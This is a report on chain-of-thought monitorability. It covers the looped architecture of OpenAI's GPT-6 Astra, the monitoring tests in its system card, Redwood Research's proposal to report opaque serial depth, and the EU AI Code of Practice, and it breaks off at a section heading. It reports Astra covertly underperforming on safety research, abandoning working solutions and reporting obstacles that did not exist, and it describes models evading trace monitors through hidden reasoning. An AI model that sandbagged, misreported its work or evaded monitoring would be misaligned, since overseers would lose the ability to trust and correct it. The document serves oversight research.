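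Staff may also become less willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators could keep their formal access but lose the conversations from which they would learn which records to request.

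## GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper architecture

In early September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a news report claimed that a new technique had improved the model's performance while hiding more of its reasoning. If the report was right, OpenAI had accepted a less monitorable model in exchange for a commercial advantage. Judging that accusation required details of Astra's architecture that OpenAI had not published.

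### From the news report to the system card

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers of a model several times before the model produces the next token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from the next day, says the article also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep Astra's traces legible. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

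Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a nonprofit working on AI safety standards, responded on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that "the depth of the computation graph" of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. He conceded that monitoring through reasoning traces was becoming less reliable, but said this was not because of changes in architecture. Several colleagues, including Korbak and Balesni, soon made similar statements.

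Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the extent of the looping, which implies that Astra does loop to some extent. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's article and said that Astra did write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked for such reporting.

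### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it once through a stack of layers. A model with recurrent depth feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, and writes no text between passes.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains this with Nanbeige 4.2, a small open-weight model. It has 22 layers and runs them twice, so each token goes through 44 layers of processing. The model takes up no more memory than an ordinary 22-layer model, but it does almost twice as much computation per token.

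The extra passes allow more reasoning between one written token and the next. Suppose each step of a calculation takes ten layers. A 40-layer model can do four steps before it has to write down a result, so it would write six results during a 24-step calculation. If the model runs its layers twice, it can do eight steps at a time and would write only three results, so a monitor reading the trace would see half as many.

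Recurrent depth does not remove the reasoning trace. The looping ends when the model produces a token, and according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, no more hidden information passes from one token to the next than in an ordinary transformer. Looped models can write traces, and Astra does, so Kahn is wrong to write that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka thinks the plausible concern is that a model with more passes may need to write fewer intermediate steps.

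### What the loop saves

Kahn also writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but does not name the studies. That seems to contradict Raschka's account that looping almost doubles the computation. Whether looping saves computation depends partly on which model it is compared with, and memory use can fall while computation rises.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an illustrative estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. On that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform as well as an ordinary one with 10 trillion and need about 28% less memory for its weights. But if it ran all of its layers twice, it would use as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters, 45% more than the 10-trillion-parameter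 model.

A looped model could still save computation overall by writing less. Suppose an ordinary 40-layer model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a model that runs 40 layers twice solves it in 400. The ordinary model runs a layer 40,000 times and the looped model 32,000 times, a saving of 20%. The saving comes from the shorter trace, which also makes the looped model harder to monitor because the monitor has 60% less text to read.

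Mixture-of-Recursions, a published design, also saves compute by using a learned router to give extra passes only to the tokens that need them. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, runs about 30% faster than an unlooped model that does the same work per token, because it uses memory bandwidth more efficiently.

All of these figures come from research models or speculation. OpenAI has not published Astra's size, its number of passes or how much looping saved, so outsiders can't estimate the monitorability tax, which here means what an equally capable model without looping would have cost OpenAI to build.

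### What OpenAI measured

For Astra's system card, OpenAI compared monitors that could read only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The trace-only monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed as traces grew longer. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. Most of the decline came from short traces, some of them empty, that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed.

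On two tests, Astra's scores stayed lower even when its traces were long. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted the model's answers, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to that opinion. A monitor would have trouble detecting that influence however much the model wrote.

Monitors that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But monitors that read everything, including the chain of thought, generally did worse on Astra. This second result matters most in practice because OpenAI's production monitoring also reads everything.

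OpenAI then told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the trace caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly 100% of Sol's. In a separate hacking test, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace made the monitor catch fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack in that test. But on the knowledge test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors, even though it could see the actions.

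Astra did not seem able to conceal long reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve while programming, each of which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra could probably evade monitoring only for misbehaviour that requires little written reasoning.

However, the range of tasks that models can do with little written reasoning has grown. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes about half the time, while Sol could do the same for problems that take 3.6 minutes. The Institute cautioned that it had little time for the analysis and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Even if Astra's true figure were half as large, it would be more than four times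 Sol's.

OpenAI released Astra partly because the model behaved better in the company's alignment tests. In a simulation using 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged 53% fewer serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra than for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the traces, so part of the improvement could be due to traces that reveal less. Less revealing traces probably don't explain all of it, because other tests that judged Astra by its actions also found large improvements.

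In November, OpenAI reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research without being instructed to hide anything. It had abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist, according to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a follow-up test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when OpenAI presented tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. Sol had not shown the same problem.

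### More layers, or a dial

Raschka considers looping a "tiny architectural tweak". Extra passes add hidden computation, as extra layers do, and he expects the same reduction in written reasoning when a developer moves from a smaller ordinary model to a larger one. Another commentator, thebes, argued that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. On this view, monitorability depends on total depth, and OpenAI has kept that depth close to that of a model from 2023.

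Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that Pachocki's statement was also consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. A developer that wants a deeper ordinary model has to train a new one, and the extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive. A developer with a looped model might train it cheaply with a few passes and add more later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, can use 64 passes, although it was rarely trained with that many.

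I think this is a real difference between looping and adding layers, but the research does not show that developers would gain much from it. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes hardly improved the model and made training much slower. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature survey in which the larger looped models use fewer passes than Huginn, with four in one model and two in Loopie. Some models also became unstable when run with more passes than they were trained with. None of these models is close to Astra in size, so the best number of passes for a frontier model could be quite different.

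Several critics worried less about Astra than about its successors and imitators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Kahn adds that models that write less of their reasoning have another commercial attraction, since rivals find them harder to copy by training on their outputs.

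People also disagree about how reassuring a factor of two is. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, consulted specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what computations of limited depth can do. They told him that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Joey Yudelson, by contrast, roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena. If the relationship is smooth, doubling the depth would improve evasion by only about 30%.

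The guess in the LessWrong post is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to devise a robust way of deceiving its monitors without writing anything down, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. If so, Astra itself is not the main danger, and it matters a great deal whether OpenAI can increase the depth further.

### Four causes, two effects

In a study published on 10 November 2026, OpenAI used two proxies for monitorability: reasoning without a trace and control over the trace. Each of the four parts of development it examined mainly affected one of the two.

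| Part of development | Effect OpenAI reported | What the pledges cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better also reason better without a trace | Nothing |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace | The Forum prefers designs that need traces for serial reasoning, all else equal; OpenAI's pledge doesn't mention architecture |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace | OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on traces; rewards on outputs are allowed |
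| Training on text from other models | Can increase control over the trace | The Forum advises against training traces to look nice |

The study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors, so a rise in control is a warning sign rather than a direct measure of danger.

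Given these distinctions, OpenAI's defence of Astra is incomplete. In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the increase in Astra's control over its traces. This agrees with the November study and with the rise in Astra's control during reinforcement learning. But the statement does not cover Astra's ability to reason without a trace, which, according to the study, some architectural changes improve. OpenAI attributed the lower monitorability scores partly to a reduced need to write reasoning down, so architecture may have contributed to them.

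A rough calculation shows why Pachocki's figure does not rule this out. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the problems a model could solve without a trace. By that rule, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, a little over three doublings, would take about 2.3 times Sol's depth. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

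Looping may not have caused the jump. The post presents the 1.3 figure without much confidence, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. Better pretraining is a strong alternative explanation. draganover collected evidence that improvements in text prediction consistently make models better at reasoning without a reasoning trace, and argued that architectural improvements can add to the effect. Both may have contributed to Astra's jump, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show how much each contributed.

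### Whether OpenAI broke its pledge

OpenAI's April pledge covers only strong, direct optimisation pressure on traces. Looping changes how a model computes its next token but does not reward or penalise anything in the trace, so OpenAI could have used any number of loops without breaking this pledge. It also kept its promise to report monitorability results, and published far more about Astra's weaknesses than that promise required.

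The Frontier Model Forum's design norm comes closest to Adler's red line. Astra still seems to need a written trace for long reasoning, so OpenAI can argue that it followed the norm. If looping let the model take more steps between written tokens, OpenAI moved in the direction the norm advises against, but it could answer that all else was not equal because the model was cheaper or more capable. Adler's red line was an expectation among safety researchers. I found no document in which OpenAI promised not to use recurrent depth, so his charge fails as a claim about OpenAI's written commitments.

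OpenAI made a broader commitment in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well outside the situations they trained on. This comes closer to an outcome pledge than anything else OpenAI has published. The company also noted that monitoring could use a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning traces. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported two months later that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Because OpenAI did not say what the limit was, nobody outside the company can tell whether this change brought it closer to the limit or past it.

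Outsiders also lacked the facts to settle the argument about architecture. Greenblatt had asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with much greater depth, whether the model was unusually good at hidden reasoning, and whether its design made further increases in depth natural. In the system card, OpenAI answered only the question about hidden reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's result suggests that Astra is unusually good at it. To answer the others, OpenAI would have to disclose how many layers and passes Astra uses, whether the number of passes varies between tokens, how many passes it used in training, and how performance changes with more passes. Pachocki's comparison also depends on the depth of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published, as far as I know.

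Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture, but by early December I had found no layer count, number of passes or estimate of the savings. On 5 December, after the November study came out, draganover still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped. In the spring, METR concluded that the models it assessed could not reason at length without writing their reasoning out, but that was before Astra.

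OpenAI could test how looping affects monitorability by running Astra with more or fewer passes, if the model still works that way, and repeating the monitorability tests. Outsiders with access only to the public product can't do this. They also can't repeat the simpler test of how well Astra reasons without written reasoning, because OpenAI used a setting that turns it off and had no plans to release that setting.

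## Redwood Research's proposal for externally verified reports on model architecture

Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released Astra. The proposal asks AI companies to publish verified figures on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, share their evidence on monitorability with outside reviewers, and adopt a public policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. This would give outsiders some of the facts they lacked in the argument over Astra.

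### What developers would report

The reports on architecture would focus on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. A company would publish roughly how this depth varies across its models, ideally including the largest depth in regular use and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would also disclose whether its models exchange information or store shared memories in a form people can't read.

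The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A report in March 2027 would cover any internal model that at least matched the best public models of September 2026, even a prototype never meant for release. Redwood includes prototypes so that public research can keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon an unmonitorable design more easily at an early stage. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, so a survey of public models alone could miss models involved in such attacks.

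Companies would publish their views and evidence on monitorability and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check that each company had described its evidence accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. Redwood's review of OpenAI's accidental trace grading was a step in this direction, but Redwood worked from a draft post and conversations with staff.

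Redwood would like the evidence to include stress tests. In one kind, similar to SHADE-Arena, testers measure how often a model completes a secret harmful task without a monitor catching it. They start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, then train the model to evade the monitor. Without this training, a model might underperform on purpose. Testers could also study misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest reasoning steps missing from the trace. In a more expensive test, investigators would diagnose models with deliberately built-in faults to see whether a new architecture makes the faults harder to explain.

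Redwood suggests that companies share evidence and undergo outside review again about every six months. A company might also need a new review whenever an architecture or training method produced a near-frontier model with significantly greater depth, or whenever the company found a new technique for increasing depth. Redwood does not specify how large an increase would be significant.

In the policy, a company would explain which architectures it thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning, what test results would persuade it that such an architecture could still be monitored safely, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would publish any later changes. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain how it would tell when monitoring had degraded to the limit it mentioned in Astra's system card.

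Before Redwood's proposal, a commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for latent reasoning) had argued that monitorability tests alone would overestimate safety, and that commitments should cover both architecture and test results. A model may write informative traces in a test even though its architecture would let it reason at length without them.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

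Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind adapted the measure from the mathematical theory of circuits in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations that each combine at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so the measure counts only the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

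Brown-Cohen and his colleagues then mark the points where the model produces something readable, such as a token of text, and measure the longest path from one such point to the next. Formally, the depth is the length of that path in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is impractical for a large model, so they calculate the depth of some circuit that computes the function. The true depth may be lower than this figure but can't be higher.

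They calculated by hand that the open-weight Gemma 3 models have depths from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion parameters). They also released a program that estimates depth from a model's code in a few seconds. Its estimates for these models are about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing how many questions about the model's reasoning a reader can answer from the text, or looking at what training encouraged the model to write. Redwood chose a version of the second approach, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) sets out in detail. A token counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or computer code. The developer must also not have added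 symbols with no human meaning, or modified the model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal numbers.

A company can apply these rules before it trains a model, so the measure can help it decide what to build. But later damage to the trace doesn't change the result, so a company could grade traces until they were illegible or misleading and still report the same depth. Depth is therefore evidence about whether a company kept an architecture pledge, but almost no evidence about whether it kept a process pledge.

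The table shows how some changes affect depth under Redwood's rules.

| Change to an ordinary model | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| It writes a longer trace | Almost none, because each token is a readable stop |
| Training makes its trace garbled | None |
| It runs all its layers *k* times per token | Multiplies depth by *k* |
| It reasons for 1,000 steps in internal numbers | Multiplies depth by 1,000 |
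| It stores and rereads memories that people can't read | Increases depth with each link in the chain of memories |

### From layers to serial operations

Suppose a developer changes a 40-layer model so that a block of 10 layers runs four times for each token, while the other 30 layers still run once. Each token now passes through 30 + 4 × 10 = 70 layers, so the effective depth is 1.75 times the original.

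For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues convert layers to serial operations with an approximate formula:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. If the model in the example uses 8,192 numbers per token and reads up to 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer then takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. The depth is 40 × 86 = 3,440 for the original model and 70 × 86 = 6,020 for the looped one.

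The formula seems accurate enough for this purpose. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers, it gives 1,976, while Redwood Research got 1,954 by going through the model operation by operation.

An increase of 1.75 times is large by historical standards. Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year if past trends continue, so the looped model in the example would be nearly three years ahead of that trend. Reasoning entirely in internal numbers would be a far bigger change, as the table shows.

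The calculation also assumes that looping doesn't open a path from one token to the next. Transformers store some intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Sheffield and colleagues note that in one published variant of looping, passes at different depths share these stored results, and the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If each new token in the example extended the hidden path by one run of the 10-layer block, 1,000 tokens would extend it by 10,000 layers. A verifier who asked only how many times the block runs would miss this growth.

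### Why a multiple is better than a raw figure

The smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood's method, 4,490 by Google DeepMind's hand calculation and 5,728 by its program. Redwood's figure is lower mainly because its rules allow more complicated operations to count as one step. None of the figures is wrong, but a company could make a model look shallower by choosing a favourable method.

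Redwood therefore suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, using the same method for both. Anyone can check the calculation for the open-weight model. The looped model in the example would be about 3.1 times as deep as the smallest Gemma 3 by Redwood's method. A company that used Redwood's method for its own model and Google DeepMind's hand calculation for Gemma would report a multiple of only 1.3. To prevent such mismatches, Redwood wants companies to publish their method and apply any simplification to both models.

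A multiple of a secret model's depth, such as Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, is less useful.

### Confirming a figure without seeing the design

Redwood thinks an outside evaluator could verify a depth report without seeing any model's architecture, and that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report concerns to the evaluator "could be sufficient". The proposal does not describe the interviews, but an evaluator could ask engineers separately to answer four yes-or-no questions: did they follow the published method, is the list of models complete, can anyone run a model at a greater depth than reported, and does anything other than readable text pass from one token to a later pass? The evaluator should also speak to people who allocate computing power, since they may know about a large prototype missing from the list.

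METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes model architecture, so interviews may be the only way for METR to confirm a depth figure there.

The method works less well if staff want to conceal something. Suppose ten employees know a figure is false and each has a 20% chance of telling the evaluator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is 89%. If only three know, it falls to 49%. The decisions wouldn't really be independent, because colleagues share an employer, hold the same equity and have the same fear of dismissal. A company could also keep knowledge of an unusual design within a small team, which it might do anyway to protect the design from rivals.

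A whistleblowing channel helps only if employees trust it, and the law may not protect every report they would want to make. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably made that trust harder to build there. The evaluator must also be free to act on what employees report, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI only partly allow this.

Google DeepMind's program offers a stronger check. The developer could run it on the model's code on its own premises while the evaluator watched, and show the evaluator only the result. The program needs the architecture but not the trained weights. It supports only some operations, so someone would have to extend it for a new design. Someone also has to specify which points in the computation are readable. The evaluator would still need evidence that the code belonged to the model being evaluated. Interviews with staff could help, and they would be more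 convincing if staff knew that the evaluator might ask to see the program run.

### Ability without a trace

As an alternative or additional measure, Redwood suggests comparing what a model can do without a reasoning trace to what it can do overall. Both would be summarised with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A company would estimate how much a new architecture raises each score, then compare those increases with the historical relationship between the two scores.

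Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that past models gained one point without a reasoning trace for every two points they gained overall. If a new architecture raises the overall score by six points, the trend predicts a gain of three points without a trace. An actual gain of nine would mean the architecture had improved hidden reasoning by six points more than expected. An outside evaluator could verify this by running or observing the tests, without learning how many layers the model has.

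This comparison is closer to what overseers care about than depth is, and it would also detect improvements in hidden reasoning that come from better training. The UK AI Security Institute produced evidence of this kind when it tested Astra on mathematics problems without a reasoning trace, although it didn't compare the result with a trend in overall ability. Redwood writes that the tests would ideally focus on the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight.

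The test may understate a model's ability, because a model told to answer at once may not try hard or may underperform on purpose. Redwood Research recommends fine-tuning the model on similar tasks to bring out its ability, but warns that heavy fine-tuning could teach it things it couldn't do before. A company that wanted a low score could fine-tune less. The test also requires a trained model, so the company learns the result only after it has paid for the training, whereas it can calculate depth in advance.

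### What a depth figure can't settle

Geoffrey Irving objected to Pachocki's reassurance on the grounds that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low, and his objection applies equally to a verified figure. Theorists believe that circuits of limited depth and reasonable size can't compute many simple functions, which is the basis for thinking that long reasoning has to pass through the trace. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the results for transformers are asymptotic: they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. An evaluator can't use them to determine whether 6,020 operations are enough to plan a particular act of sabotage.

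There is also no agreed threshold. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a proposal by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, to treat a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger counts about 400 serial operations in one pass through GPT-3, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times and stay within the threshold. Redwood's count for the far smaller Gemma model is almost five times as high, so a threshold is of little use without an agreed method of counting.

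Irving's objection would defeat a rule that declared every model below some depth safe, but Redwood proposes reports rather than a limit, and outsiders could still learn of a sudden change from a report. Redwood knows of no open-weight model with a readable trace and a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that. A verified depth in the millions would show that a company had moved to a very different kind of model. A 1.75-fold increase is harder to interpret. According to an uncertain rule cited in the debate over Astra, the length of problems that a model can solve without a trace doubles each time its number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. By that rule, a 1.75-fold increase would more than quadruple the length, though repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

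A high depth measurement can also be a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small groups of numbers, which adds about 200 operations in each of its 61 layers, or about 12,200 in total. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the measure, because each rescaling handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't support dangerous reasoning. A company could explain such an anomaly to an evaluator without revealing much. Kimi K3's method of carrying information between tokens also increases its depth, but Redwood finds that somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

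The more serious gap is that the longest path may grow only a little when a group of models does far more hidden computation. For example, 1,000 agents that work in parallel and exchange internal numbers instead of text can do about 1,000 times as much hidden computation as one agent. Had the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated this way, METR would have had far less evidence, even if each agent's depth was unremarkable. Redwood therefore also asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate. It has suggested tracking the total computation a group can do without passing through readable text, but that total also rises as ordinary models grow, so it is mainly useful for detecting very large jumps.

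### Trade secrets and the developers' position

Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. A depth multiple alone reveals fairly little. If a company reported 3.1 times the depth of the smallest Gemma 3, a rival that guessed 80 to 90 operations per layer could infer that each token passes through roughly 67 to 76 layers. The rival wouldn't know whether the model had that many layers or looped through fewer. Pachocki's public comparison suggests that OpenAI, at least, can tolerate disclosing a rough multiple.

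Other parts of the proposal would be commercially riskier for companies. Redwood wants them to indicate how much they invest in architectures that allow more latent reasoning, for example by giving the rough share of research computing and the number of researchers involved. This could show rivals which designs looked promising. Reports on unreleased prototypes could do the same, and news of a large jump in depth might encourage others to copy it. Publishing the spread of depths without naming the models would reduce the risk, as would giving the details only to the evaluator.

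I found no public reply to the proposal from a developer, but some companies already do parts of it. OpenAI publishes monitorability results in its system cards, and four companies have given METR information about their architectures in confidence. None of these disclosures has given the public an independently verified figure for the depth of a closed frontier model.

Redwood proposes no penalty for a company that refuses to report or breaks its own policy. But a company that published the policy and then ignored it would have broken a specific written commitment. Adler could not show that this had happened in the case of Astra.

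## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can already demand some of the information Redwood wants companies to report, and can fine a company that withholds it. The office enforces the duties that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has imposed since 2 August 2025 on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. A Code of Practice describes how companies can meet these duties.

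The Code gives outside evaluators some access to reasoning traces, but it does not forbid trace grading. A company that broke its own pledge about traces would risk a fine only if it also broke the Act, for example by misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request.

### What the Code says about traces

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions reasoning traces. That chapter uses "Signatories will" to impose duties and words such as "e.g." to mark examples. By that test, none of its passages on traces is a recommendation.

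| Subject | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outside evaluators after release | "the chains-of-thought of the model version(s)", "if available" | Duty |
| Access for teams that test the model, inside or outside the company | "chains-of-thought", "as appropriate" | Duty, with room for judgement |
| Monitoring after release | "hidden chains-of-thought" | Example that signatories must take into account |
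| Cleaning training data | Data that might cause "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" | Example of a safety measure |
| New safety measures | "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | Example of a safety measure |
| Reports to the AI Office on changes in risk | "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | Example of relevant information |
| Soundness of tests | Reasoning traces that are "legible by evaluators" | Example of how to show that a test is sound |

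The first duty is the most useful to outsiders. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and the version with the fewest safety measures, along with the traces of both. The Code does not say that these must be raw traces, so a company could try to offer summaries. Offering only summaries would be hard to defend, because the duty on access for testing lists traces alongside the model's internal activity and other technical details. A company need not provide this access after release if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

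The Code also protects what these evaluators publish. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection under its agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some passages that never mention traces are more relevant to trace grading. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety measures, and the Code's example is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. Penalising traces had this effect in OpenAI's original experiment. Signatories must also test whether anything has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" their safety measures, to the extent that their case for safety depends on them. A company that relies on reading traces should therefore test whether its models can evade this monitoring, but it may still grade the traces.

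### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

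Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show it complies with the Act, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Code is voluntary, and according to its opening pages, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

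A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must "demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta didn't sign, so it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods of assessing and reducing systemic risk are good enough. It has not promised to show evaluators its models' reasoning traces, so the AI Office would have to argue that the AI Act itself requires this.

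### What signatories tell the AI Office

Each signatory to the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out when it tests its models, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

The company must then carry out the measures in its Framework. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, it must assess whether it has and record any lapses. If it had written "our graders never see reasoning traces" in the Framework, the Code would require it to keep the traces from graders. The company could later delete the sentence but would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

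A Model Report covers one model, or several related ones, and is normally due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. In the report, the company describes the model's architecture and training, gives its test results and justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The report also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. Those samples come from tests, so they can't show what graders saw during training.

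The report must include information that helps the AI Office understand major changes in risk, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient. The signatory must also describe the architecture in detail if the AI Office asks. The AI Office may therefore be able to learn how many layers and passes GPT-6 Astra uses. The public might not learn this, because signatories publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

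A pledge does not become law when a company writes it into either document. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but following the Code is only one way to comply. The consequences of a false statement about traces depend on where the company made it.

| Where the company made the statement | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Blog post or system card | Nothing directly, though the AI Office can ask about it |
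| Framework | The company has departed from the Code and has a weaker case that it complies with the Act |
| Model Report | The same, and the company may have to correct the report |
| Reply to a formal information request | The Commission can fine the company for the reply itself |
| Commitment that the Commission has made binding | The Commission can reopen proceedings that may end in a fine |

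### What the Commission can demand

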